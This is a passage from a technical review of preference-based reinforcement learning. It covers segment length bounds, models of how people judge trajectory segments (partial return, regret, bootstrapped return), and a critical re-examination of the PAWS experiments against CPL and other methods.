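The way the team scaled the judge's certainty may also have hurt the methods that compare whole trajectories. A given difference in average reward per step had the same effect at every horizon. Long trajectories from the same policy tend to have similar averages, because good and bad stretches balance out. The judge's probability of preferring the better trajectory would therefore move closer to 50% as the horizon grew, and 50 answers would give less information about which trajectory was better. A person who responds to the difference in total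 reward might find long trajectories easier to tell apart.

SP3O also departed from the theorem by sampling segments uniformly from the whole trajectory instead of favouring early ones. The team chose uniform sampling for simplicity and because they measured total reward without discounting. The results therefore support the practical algorithm more directly than the theory behind it.

### More segments or fewer

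Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study segment length in a setting where they can prove how fast any algorithm can learn. They divide each episode of H steps into m equal segments. After each segment, the learner receives feedback on that segment alone, with no comparison to another. With **sum feedback**, the learner receives the segment's total reward plus some noise. With **binary feedback**, it receives a thumbs up or thumbs down, with the probability of a thumbs up given by the logistic function of the segment's total reward. The algorithms use this feedback to estimate a reward for each state and action and then plan with those estimates, so they resemble standard RLHF more than SP3O.

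Du and colleagues measure performance by cumulative regret, the total expected reward that the learner loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. This differs from the regret of a segment.

With sum feedback, the number of segments m hardly affects the best achievable regret, which grows in proportion to √(HK) and depends on m only through a logarithm. Suppose that each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. One report on the whole episode then has a variance of H. Ten reports on tenths of the episode have a variance of H/10 each, so their sum also has a variance of H. The learner only needs to know which policy has the highest total, so the finer reports don't help much.

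With binary feedback, the bound on regret contains the factor exp(H r_max / (2m)), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. When a segment's total reward is large, the logistic curve is almost flat, so good and slightly worse behaviour both get a thumbs up nearly every time. Shorter segments have smaller totals, where the curve is steep, so the feedback varies more with quality.

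Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend these results to very large state spaces by describing each state and action with d known features. Their lower bound for binary feedback is proportional to

exp(H r_max / (2m)) × d√(Km).

The table gives the values of the parts that depend on m when H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, as in the experiments by Du and colleagues.

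| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | exp(25/m) | exp(25/m) × √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 148 | 332 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

Going from one segment to 20 makes a very large difference, but the last column is lowest at 50 segments and then rises slightly. Once the curve is steep, cutting into more segments only makes each answer depend on less reward. In experiments with nine states, five actions and 30,000 episodes, Du and colleagues found that regret rose sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to one.

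More segments also require more questions, so a fixed number of answers covers more episodes when each episode has fewer segments. With that budget, the average loss per episode in Liu's lower bound is proportional to m × exp(25/m), which is smallest at 25 segments of four steps each. With sum feedback under the same budget, a single report per episode is best. These figures follow from the bounds but aren't in either paper. They show how the bounds scale and aren't recommended lengths for real tasks.

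Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each trajectory after seeing it. In their analysis, this gives no substantial advantage, and equal lengths give the best bound. The difficulty of learning from a segment grows exponentially with its length, so lengthening one segment adds more difficulty than shortening another removes. With r_max = 0.5, two segments of 10 steps contribute about 301 to the relevant sum, while segments of 16 and 4 steps contribute about 2,992. The analysis assumes that people judge every segment equally reliably. Du and colleagues give the example of rating a car as it passes an intersection, reverses or parks. A person may find it easier to judge a complete manoeuvre than two halves of it, even if cutting by manoeuvre makes the segments unequal in length.

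The exponential penalty for long segments is probably milder when people compare segments than when they give binary feedback. Suppose two long segments have total rewards of 50 and 49. Both would get a thumbs up almost every time, but a person comparing them would choose the better one 73% of the time, because the comparison depends only on the difference of 1. With 50 answers per pair, SP3O can also estimate moderate differences fairly well, which brings it closer to sum feedback. It loses information as binary feedback does only when the differences are so large that the answers become unanimous.

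Shorter segments would reduce those differences if people judged only the rewards inside them, but not necessarily under the preference model that Assmus and colleagues assume. In that model, shortening a segment moves reward from the part people see to the part they predict, and the total can stay just as large. Du and colleagues' argument for short segments therefore applies to SP3O only if people mostly ignore what happens after a segment ends.

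## What people judge when they compare two segments

The argument over segment length depends partly on whether people look beyond the end of a clip. Standard RLHF assumes they add up only the rewards inside it. SP3O assumes they also predict what the robot will do next, and CPL assumes they judge how good its decisions were. These assumptions can predict opposite answers for the same pair of clips and affect how an algorithm should use the scores it learns.

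### Three models of a preference

All three models put a score for each segment into the Bradley-Terry formula. A segment has N steps, starting in state s₀ and ending in state s_N. V* and Q* are the values under the best possible policy.

| Model | Score of the segment |
|---|---|
| Partial return | r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{N−1} |
| Regret | −[V*(s₀) − Q*(s₀, a₀)] − … − [V*(s_{N−1}) − Q*(s_{N−1}, a_{N−1})] |
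| Reward plus future return | r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{N−1} + V(s_N) |

Each bracket in the middle row is the regret of one step, which is the negated optimal advantage of its action. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other, so the segment with less regret should win. (The formula that Assmus and colleagues print for this model has the sign reversed, which would make people prefer the worse segment.)

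In the bottom row, V is the person's own estimate of the return after the segment ends. SP3O uses a discounted version that assumes the policy shown in the segment continues afterward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) calls the general form the **bootstrapped return** and lets V be any estimate, even a wrong one.

Knox and colleagues (2023) show that partial return and regret can predict different preferences. In a simple grid task, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments each last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2, and the partial return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. One segment heads straight for the goal and has a regret of 0. The other heads away from it and has a regret of 4, because each wrong step wastes a move and takes another to undo. The regret model predicts that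 people will choose the direct segment 98% of the time.

When every action has only one possible result, regret has a simpler form. In that case Q*(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁), so the regret of one step is

V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁).

Adding up the steps, the value of every state between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel and leave

regret = V*(s₀) − [r₀ + … + r_{N−1} + V*(s_N)].

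If the segment that heads away starts five moves from the goal, it ends seven moves away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

Unlike reward plus future return, regret includes V*(s₀), so it accounts for how good the starting position is. Suppose the bad segment starts three moves from the goal and ends five away, while the good one starts ten away and ends eight away. With accurate estimates of the future, reward plus future return is −7 for the bad segment and −10 for the good one. A model based on these values predicts that people will choose the bad segment 95% of the time, although its regret is still 4 and the good segment's is still 0.

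If two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, and nothing is random, all three models make the same prediction, so comparing such segments can't distinguish between the models.

When actions have random results, the terms no longer cancel, because Q* is an average over all possible outcomes. For example, the gamble yields 2 with a probability of 10% and −2 otherwise, while a safe action yields 0. The gamble has a regret of 1.6 whether it wins or loses, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the safe action 83% of the time, even over a gamble that won. A person who judges by results would choose the winning gamble 88% of the time. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how they are asked.

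### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

According to the 2022 paper, if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments would be enough to find the best policies. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are best in every state. This result holds whether people's answers are noisy or perfectly consistent.

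Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can fail this test in three situations:

- **Perfectly consistent answers.** Suppose that a risky action either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability, and a safe action pays 0. People rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whatever the prize. But the risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9.
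- **Episodes that can end early.** The constant that comparisons leave open then affects which policy is best.
- **Segments of one step.** The discount factor has no effect on a single reward, so the comparisons carry no information about it.

Noisy answers solve the problem of the prize in principle, because the frequency of each answer shows how large the gap in reward is. But estimating the gap this way may take an impractical amount of data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, in a million comparisons of a win with the safe action, people would choose the safe action about 17 times if the prize is 11 and about 123 times if it is 9.

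Regret has an advantage here, but people can only judge by it if they already know which actions are best, so their answers contain the solution to the task. With partial return, they only have to recognise good results, and the algorithm works out how to reach them.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues studied how people judge by having workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compare pairs of routes taken by a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, coins added 1, and roadblocks subtracted 1. The workers learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs each. After the team removed people who had misunderstood the task or been inattentive, 1,812 judgements from 50 people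 remained.

The team designed the map so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find from most squares. This tested the regret model under conditions that partly violated its assumptions.

| Model | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts the answers better, but neither model predicts them well. A model would get a loss of 0.62 by giving every actual choice a probability of about 54%, and a loss of 0.57 by giving each one about 57%. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 under any model.

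A second, more direct test showed that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position had improved more. The rank correlations were about 0.3 and highly significant, so people took into account more than the rewards inside the segment. Christiano's Enduro result supports this, since people there rewarded progress towards passing a car. But the correlation test combined the values of the start and end states into one number, so it doesn't show whether people allow for one segment starting from a better state, which matters for SP3O. Nothing on the map was random, so the experiment also can't distinguish people who judge decisions from people who judge how much a segment improved the van's prospects.

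The team then learned reward functions from the human answers under each model and calculated the best policy for each reward function. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often. With 181 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's usually earned slightly more. The team had collected some of the pairs to help the partial return model. Without those pairs, its policies did worse than driving at random. In simulations on 100 random maps, where each model learned from answers that followed its own assumptions, the regret model did better at every dataset size.

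This way of learning from regret is hard to scale up because calculating regret requires the values of the best policy for a reward function that changes with every training update. Knox and colleagues approximated these values using policies prepared in advance, for a reward function with only six features. Learning the advantage directly avoids this calculation.

### One loss, two readings

Because partial return and regret share one loss, the same comparisons train the same step score g under either model. Whether g approximates the reward or the optimal advantage depends only on how people judged. (Reward plus future return needs a second function for the value of the end state.)

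Knox and colleagues (2023) study the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm treats g as a reward, as standard RLHF does. If g is the exact advantage, this mistake does no harm. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that when a reward function's highest value in every state is zero, a policy is optimal exactly when it always takes an action with the highest immediate reward.

The proof is short. No reward is above zero, so no policy can have a return above zero, and V*(s) ≤ 0. Every state has an action that pays zero, so a policy that always takes such an action has a return of zero, and V*(s) ≥ 0. The value of every state is therefore zero, which gives

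Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × 0 = r(s, a).

The optimal advantage satisfies the condition because the best action in every state has, by definition, an advantage of zero. Using it as the reward in reinforcement learning therefore gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever discount factor the algorithm uses.

Using advantages as the reward can even speed up learning. When the learner is five moves from an open door, staying still earns the same reward as the right move but has a lower advantage, so the learner gets immediate feedback on the mistake. On 100 random grid tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 simulated comparisons than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantages. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why standard RLHF works well even though its assumption about people is poor.

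### When the learned advantage is inexact

A learned advantage usually violates the theorem's condition because comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the scores. The best action in a state may therefore score above or below zero.

Suppose that every score in the simple grid task is 1.5 too high. Bumping into the edge of the grid wastes one move, so its true advantage is −1 and its learned score is 0.5. With no discounting, a policy that maximises its total score will bump into the edge forever, because each bump adds 0.5 and reaching the goal would end the episode. A policy that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still goes straight to the goal, because the error is the same for every action.

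The danger comes from loops, which are segments that end in the state where they started. If the scores around any loop add up to more than zero, reinforcement learning produces a policy that never finishes. If the scores around every loop add up to less than zero, the policy always finishes, which is a mistake in tasks where the agent should keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 grids of at most ten squares, with 1,080 training runs. Treating the learned function as a reward worked exactly as well as acting on it directly in all but 75 runs. The highest total around any loop and whether the best policy finishes the task together correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75. In the other two, both approaches were near-optimal. The tasks were small and deterministic, and the answers were simulated, so the low failure rate is weak evidence about robots.

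One remedy is to include segments in which the episode ends early and fill the missing steps with dummy steps that have zero reward. Adding a constant to the score of every real step then changes the sum of a three-step segment with one real step by that constant, but changes the sum of a full segment by three times the constant. The constant no longer cancels, so the comparisons carry information about it. In tests on 30 grids, this moved the best action's score closer to zero, though not all the way. Without the dummy steps, reinforcement learning on the scores did poorly, while acting on the scores directly was hardly affected.

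Another remedy is to subtract the best action's score from every action's score in each state, which makes the condition hold exactly. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it would remove useful information if people had actually judged by partial return.

Mistaking a reward for an advantage can be worse. Marklund and Van Roy describe an agent in a good state that can stay there for a tiny negative reward, or move for zero reward to a bad state where every action has a reward of -1. If people compare single steps by partial return, moving gets the higher score, and a policy that acts on the scores directly goes to the bad state. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same scores would stay, because it would take the later negative rewards into account.

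| What people judge | Reinforcement learning on the scores | Acting on the scores directly |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Correct, apart from the unknown constant | Ignores what happens later |
| Regret | Correct if the best action scores zero in every state | Correct |

Calling a learned function an advantage therefore doesn't change how it is trained. The name is a claim that people judged the segments by advantage, and if the claim is true, it justifies training a policy without a value function. PAWS relies on the claim for that reason, and CPL builds it into its loss. If the claim were false, PAWS would be affected less than the agent in this example, because a segment's sum also includes rewards that follow an action within the segment. But PAWS still couldn't credit an action for rewards in later segments.

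Standard RLHF is the safer choice when nobody knows how people judged the segments, provided that the constant is harmless or can be determined from the data. It can use either kind of judgment, but it has to learn a value function, which an exact advantage would make unnecessary.

### People who don't know the best behaviour

Assmus and colleagues object that people can't judge regret without knowing the optimal policy, whereas a clip gives them some evidence of how the policy on screen will continue. Knox and colleagues accept that the regret model will fit less well where people have less expertise. Still, regret did better than partial return on a map where the best route was hard to find, so a rough sense of progress may be enough to judge regret.

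The two models can also give different scores when a generally poor policy does something well. Suppose the gripper moves perfectly to the door handle, but this policy usually lets go a moment later. Although the approach has no regret, a viewer who predicts what this policy will do next would give it a low score. SP3O needs that prediction, because the policy gradient depends on the returns of the current policy. PAWS needs a judgement of regret, because it is meant to copy the good approach and combine it with a better pull from another recording. Nobody has shown that people make the prediction SP3O needs. SP3O's experiments used a program as the judge, and the delivery experiment calculated future outcomes under the best policy.

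Marklund and Van Roy are more concerned with people who are wrong about the environment. In their example, a robot in a grid should reach a treasure to its right as quickly as possible. One segment moves left to the edge of the grid, and another moves two steps towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right will prefer the segment that goes left. An algorithm that models the grid correctly, and assumes that the person does too, will infer a large reward on the left.

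Their solution is to learn a reward function r and a separate value function V from the same comparisons. V represents the person's beliefs and r represents what the person wants, so the high score for the left edge can go into V. The algorithm then discards V and plans with r and its own knowledge of the grid. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice to separate the rewards a person has seen from those the person expects. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a person ranks segments by the long-run future they imagine after each one, then for any r and V that reproduce the full ranking, r matches the person's goals. This holds even if the imagined future is wrong, as long as the person believes that a segment's effects on the future are temporary.

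The test of this idea used two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of answers. Even on this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the two segments in each pair ended in the same square, the values of the end state cancelled and learning was faster. This is easy to arrange on a grid but difficult with recordings of a robot arm. With the 50 or 500 comparisons in the PAWS experiments, a second unknown function would probably add more ambiguity than it removed.

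PAWS and CPL cannot make this correction. If people prefer segments that go left because they are wrong about the grid, both methods train the robot to go left. An ordinary reward model doesn't solve the problem either, because the person's expectations end up in the learned reward. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of someone who prefers chess positions in which the opponent has lost a queen. A learner should conclude that the person wants to win, but could easily conclude that they want to capture queens.

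### Changing what people judge

If people can judge in more than one way, a team could ask for the kind of judgement its algorithm needs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery task. They showed some people the partial return or regret of each segment and trained others to calculate it. They changed only the question for a third group. The control groups got none of this help and, in most of the experiments, answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?"

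The table shows whether each change brought people's answers closer to the intended model, and whether the answers then produced a better reward function.

| Change | Intended model | People per group | Shift in answers | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 | Significant | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 | Significant | Better |
| Training on the same task | Partial return | 10 | Significant | Worse |
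| Training on the same task | Regret | 10 | Significant | Better |
| Training on a different task | Partial return | 10 | Significant | Better |
| Training on a different task | Regret | 10 | None | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 | Significant | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Slight, not significant | Better |

Showing people the numbers worked best, but it requires the reward function that the comparisons are meant to uncover. Training is more practical. Teaching people to judge by partial return on the delivery map still moved their preferences towards it when they judged routes in a different game with a spaceship. Training on regret didn't transfer in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and those people did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained group's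 preferences already fitted the regret model better than the trained group's fitted the partial return model.

That last result, from a second game, supports the 2022 finding, although several researchers worked on both studies. It also suggests that a team using PAWS or CPL may do better to let people judge by intuition than to teach them a formula.

The wording of the question had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made little difference. The team then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could have a bad result. This case matters most for the gamble, but the results were unclear. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Asking which path people would prefer to start with was meant to make them consider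 the actual result and the van's new position, but it moved them significantly towards regret instead.

Each of these groups had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated every answer as a separate observation, so the habits of one or two people could explain some of the differences. All the participants had also learned exactly what everything on the map was worth. People who label robot videos, including those who labeled them for PAWS, have no such list of values and may judge by smoothness, speed or apparent intention.

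Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also propose collecting both kinds of judgement for the same task. An algorithm could learn from judgements of results that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgements of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake. It would need to know which question each person had answered. Otherwise, training on all the answers with the same loss would mix rewards and advantages in one function.

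## Whether whole-segment updates outperform step-level updates

PAWS relies on the assumption that people judge segments by regret. In its main experiments, a program judged the segments using a measure close to regret, so the results show how the method performs when that assumption roughly holds. These results are also the most direct evidence on whether a policy learns better from one weight per segment or one weight per step.

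### The main experiments

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten Meta-World tasks and on four simulated robots that have to run or hop. For each task, they trained a policy with soft actor-critic, kept four copies from different points in training, and recorded the same amount of behaviour from each. On Meta-World, the copies succeeded 6%, 40%, 65% and 95% of the time on average.

The best of the four policy copies also supplied the labels. The team treated its log-probabilities as advantages, as CPL does, so the program marked as preferred the segment whose actions this policy was more likely to take. Each segment appeared in only one comparison, so 50 comparisons cover 100 segments of 64 steps, or 6,400 recorded actions, and 500 comparisons cover ten times as many.

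The team tested each policy repeatedly during training, with 25 attempts per test. They averaged the results over each set of eight consecutive tests and reported the highest average. The table gives the mean success rate over the ten Meta-World tasks, with ten random seeds per task.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| IPL | 45.7% | 59.8% |
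| CPL, KL variant | 42.1% | 67.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| PAWS, plain network | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 500 comparisons, PAWS leads the Preference Transformer by almost five points. The margin of error is about 1.2 points (two standard errors, combining the errors reported for the ten tasks), so random seeds are unlikely to explain the lead. With 50 comparisons, the lead is at most 1.5 points and the margin of error is about 2.6, so the two methods are effectively tied.

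The paper's abstract claims that PAWS "consistently outperforms existing PbRL approaches", but the results for single tasks are more mixed. With 500 comparisons, one of the two PAWS versions had the highest success rate on seven tasks and tied for it on an eighth, while CPL did best on Button Press and Drawer Open. With 50 comparisons, PAWS led on five tasks and tied on one. On three others, both versions did worse than behaviour cloning, which ignores the labels:

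| Task, 50 comparisons | Behaviour cloning | PAWS, transformer | PAWS, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 54% | 44% | 40% |
| Lever Pull | 36% | 28% | 30% |
| Peg Insert Side | 33% | 24% | 23% |

Each of these gaps is about as large as its margin of error, but there is a plausible reason for them. The target effective sample size for PAWS was 10%, which with 100 segments is equivalent to ten segments, or 640 actions, while behaviour cloning learned from all 6,400. When the team varied the target between 5% and 50% on three of the tasks, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but a much larger share worked best with 50. PAWS could therefore probably do better with 50 comparisons than the main table suggests. With 500, it benefited from a setting that suited the test tasks, while the other methods kept settings from earlier work.

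The claims about locomotion are also too strong. According to the paper, both versions of PAWS beat every other method on all four robots, with either 50 or 500 comparisons. However, on HalfCheetah with 50 comparisons, the plain network version earned an average return of 810, less than five of the six other methods. On Hopper, the transformer version earned less than the Preference Transformer with 50 comparisons (484 against 500) and less than P-IQL with 500 comparisons (563 against 571). The better of the two PAWS versions came first in all eight cases. Its clearest lead was on HalfCheetah with 500 comparisons, where it earned 1,483 and the best rival earned 1,118.

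Taranovic and colleagues also list average returns for the Meta-World tasks, but that table repeats many values across methods or tasks, so the success rates are the better guide.

### The same utility model with two kinds of update

PAWS differs from the methods it is compared with in several ways, so the main table can't show the separate effect of sharing one weight across a segment. To isolate this effect better, the team ran a second experiment in which they trained the utility model as before, then used it to weight either whole segments or single steps.

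| Utility model | Comparisons | One weight per segment | One weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 50 | 51% | 40% |
| Transformer | 50 | 52% | 44% |
| Plain network | 500 | 78% | 67% |
| Transformer | 500 | 78% | 63% |

Segment weights did better than step weights in 37 of 40 pairs of results, which covered ten tasks, two models and two budgets. They tied in one pair and did slightly worse in two, both on Lever Pull. The largest gap was 96% to 64%, on Door Open with the transformer and 500 comparisons. This is strong evidence that, on these recordings, the sum of the learned scores is a better training signal than the individual scores.

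The paper also concludes that the benefit is especially large when data is scarce, but its results don't support this. As comparisons increased from 50 to 500, the gap stayed at 11 points for the plain network and grew from 8 to 15 for the transformer. If step scores were poor only because labels were scarce, ten times as many labels should have narrowed the gap.

The two kinds of update need different values of λ, but the paper doesn't say how the team chose λ for the step-level update. With the segment-level λ, the step weights would be nearly equal and the policy would be close to behaviour cloning. A fair test would give both updates the same effective sample size as a share of the data. With 50 preference comparisons, the step-level policies did worse than behaviour cloning, so their weights must not have been nearly equal, but λ may still have been a poor choice.

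The step-level update in this test also did worse than two other methods that learn scores for single steps. It reached 63% to 67% with 500 comparisons, while P-IQL reached 70.7% and the Preference Transformer reached 73.5%. PAWS beats the step-level update by 11 to 15 points, but it beats these two methods by only five to eight.

A likely reason is that these two methods also learn a value function, which can correct some misplaced credit. Suppose that hooking the door handle deserves a score of 1, but the model gives the hook 0 and each of the next four pulls 0.25. An update that weights each action by e raised to its score then gives the hook less weight than the pulls. A value function adds up the scores that follow an action, so the hook is still worth 1 if there is no discounting. This works only when credit has moved to a later step. If the model gives the hook's credit to the earlier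 approach to the handle, the value function will undervalue the hook. This explanation follows from the definition of the return, but nobody has tested it on these tasks.

### What happens as segments get shorter

In one of two tests of segment length, Taranovic and colleagues trained the transformer on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then used shorter segments only to update the policy. The average success rate fell steadily as these segments got shorter, which they take as support for using whole segments at both stages.

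Ordinary noise would produce the same pattern. Suppose an expert's steps score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average than a weaker policy's, and the remaining variation is independent across steps. The last column gives the chance that a segment from the expert has a higher total score than one from the weaker policy.

| Steps per update segment | Success rate | Chance of ranking the expert's segment higher |
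|---|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% | 92% |
| 32 | 75.8% | 84% |
| 16 | 69.9% | 76% |
| 8 | 64.3% | 69% |

For a single step the chance is 57%. The quarter of a standard deviation is an invented figure, and only the direction of the last column matters. A longer segment is a more reliable sign of which policy produced it, even if the model's score for every step is right on average. The experiment is good evidence for updating on long segments when the recordings come from policies of different skill, but weaker evidence that the mismatch between training and use causes the harm.

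In the other test, the team varied the segment length used for both training and updating. At a length of one step, the two kinds of update are identical. As segments grew to about 16 steps, the performance of step-level updates dropped sharply, and it stayed low for longer segments. The performance of segment-level updates was much more stable.

This test used far more labels than the main experiments. The team kept 1,000 segments at every length and compared 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments, 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments and so on, to keep the amount of footage roughly constant. At one step, that rule would require 640,000 pairs, but 1,000 segments can form only 499,500 different pairs. Longer segments therefore had fewer labels as well as a larger mismatch. Both kinds of update faced the same change, so the growing gap between them is more informative than the fall in either.

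The gap at 64 steps persisted with 20 times as many comparisons as in the larger main experiment. This doesn't rule out the idea that enough comparisons would fix the step scores, because these were repeated comparisons of the same segments. Any number of comparisons among 1,000 segments can determine at most 999 independent differences between their sums, and those segments contain up to 64,000 steps. Comparing more segments, especially overlapping ones, would be a better test.

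Longer segments don't always hurt methods that learn from step scores. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for reconciling the preferences of several teachers, trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning on it. With 300 questions per teacher at every segment length, it performed about as well with short segments as with long ones, and somewhat better with 50-step segments than with single steps. Each answer about a 50-step segment covered 50 times as much footage as an answer about a single step. LEMUR's long segments therefore got more data, whereas in the other experiment the short ones did, which may explain part of the disagreement. LEMUR also gathers new behaviour as it learns, which gives it some chance of exposing a wrong score.

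### Agreement with the expert inside a segment

Taranovic and colleagues measured credit assignment more directly by comparing the trained policies with the expert that supplied the labels. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.22 for policies trained with segment weights and 0.05 for those trained with step weights.

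The main text presents this as a test of how well a policy preserves the expert's ranking of segments, but the appendix describes a comparison of steps within each segment. For each of 1,000 segments per task, the team ranked the steps by how probable each recorded action was under the expert, ranked them again under the trained policy, and correlated the two rankings. This makes the result more interesting, because a method that gives every step in a segment the same weight produced a policy that distinguished between those steps better. PAWS depends on averaging over many segments, which could explain this.

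The measure doesn't track success very closely, though. On Sweep Into, segment weights gave a correlation of zero, although PAWS succeeded 74% of the time on that task in the main experiment. On Lever Pull, the correlation was −0.26, worse than the −0.10 for step weights. A policy can also score well just by resembling the expert, however its training assigned credit. The paper gives no figure for behaviour cloning, which would have shown how much of the 0.22 comes from learning to imitate.

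### Labels from people

Ten people who were not authors of the paper each labelled 50 comparisons for Button Press and 50 for Door Open. Each of the ten training runs used one person's labels, so the results vary with the labeller as well as the random seed.

| Method | Button Press | Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| CPL | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| IPL | 47.8% | 76.2% |
| CPL, KL variant | 49.0% | 54.8% |
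| P-IQL | 53.2% | 64.0% |
| Preference Transformer | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| PAWS, plain network | 56.2% | 86.0% |
| PAWS, transformer | 57.2% | 82.2% |

The text credits the plain network with the highest score on both tasks, but on Button Press the transformer was a point ahead.

Comparing two versions of PAWS with six rivals on two tasks takes 24 tests, and with that many, some differences will look significant by chance. Under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, the plain-network version's lead on Door Open remained significant against every method except the Preference Transformer. Under a more lenient correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, its lead over the Preference Transformer was also significant, as were both versions' leads over behaviour cloning on Button Press. PAWS therefore has a convincing win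 on Door Open, but on Button Press neither correction leaves a significant difference between it and any of the other methods that learn from preferences.

The behaviour cloning results in the human study are puzzling. This method ignores the labels, and the team generated the pairs as before, so its scores should be close to those in the main experiment with 50 comparisons. It succeeded 69% of the time on Button Press and 48% on Door Open in the main experiment, compared with 44.7% and 73.6% in the human study. Swapping the two task names in the human study would bring both scores within five points of the earlier ones, and would improve the overall fit for every other method as well. Nothing in the paper confirms such a mix-up. If there was one, the convincing win was on Button Press.

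### What the recordings and labels favour

In the main experiments, the best policy (the expert) produced a quarter of the recordings and labelled all the comparisons. A policy usually takes actions to which it assigns high probability, so choosing the segment that is more probable under the expert comes close to choosing the one the expert produced. PAWS could therefore succeed largely by identifying the expert's segments and copying them, and one weight per segment is enough for that.

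The success rates fit this account. PAWS never beat the best policy in its recordings on any Meta-World task, though it came within two points on Door Open and Window Close. The experiments therefore don't show whether it can combine good parts of different attempts into one better than any of them. A useful control would give equal weight to the 10% of segments with the highest learned scores and ignore the rest. The baselines include neither this control nor imitation of only the preferred segments.

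Log-probabilities may also be a rough substitute for regret. Hejna and colleagues tried several ways of estimating advantages for their own labels, including this one, and found that methods that should agree in theory gave different results. They computed regret from rewards and state values because that version usually agreed best with the others. One possible difficulty is that a log-probability depends on how precise the labelling policy is in each state. If the policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a deviation of 0.3 from the mean lowers the log-probability by 4.5, but if the standard deviation is 0.5, it lowers it by only 0.18. A few steps where the policy is precise could therefore determine the result of the whole comparison.

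Some of the rival methods were also not at their strongest. For CPL and P-IQL, Taranovic and colleagues reused settings that Hejna and colleagues had tuned with 10,000 comparisons. P-IQL trains its reward network for 50,000 steps, a number that Hejna's team called crucial to performance. With only 50 comparisons, that much training can lead the network to memorise the answers, whereas PAWS can stop early if it predicts held-out comparisons well enough. Taranovic and colleagues also don't describe giving CPL the whole-segment preference model that Hejna's team used with small sets of human labels.

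DPPO's performance can depend heavily on the set-up. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports an average score of 78.8 in its tests on locomotion recordings, against 67.8 for the Preference Transformer. On Meta-World with 500 comparisons, but without the unlabelled recordings it was designed to use, DPPO averaged about 14% success, with 9% on Sweep Into and 1% on Peg Insert Side. Taranovic and colleagues explain the poor result and leave DPPO out of their main tables, but a lack of unlabelled data also handicaps standard RLHF.

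The way the team picked the best result may also have affected the comparison. The paper lists a test every 250 updates for PAWS and every 5,000 for the other methods, so an average over eight tests covers 2,000 updates for PAWS and 40,000 for the others. The longer window could hide a brief peak in another method's performance. PAWS may train in fewer updates, which would make the shorter interval reasonable. Either way, choosing the peak requires testing the policy throughout training, which someone with only a fixed set of recordings can't do.

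These doubts about the other methods affect the main table more than the direct comparison of the two updates, which used the same utility model, recordings and labels for each. The doubts about the recordings affect both the table and the comparison.

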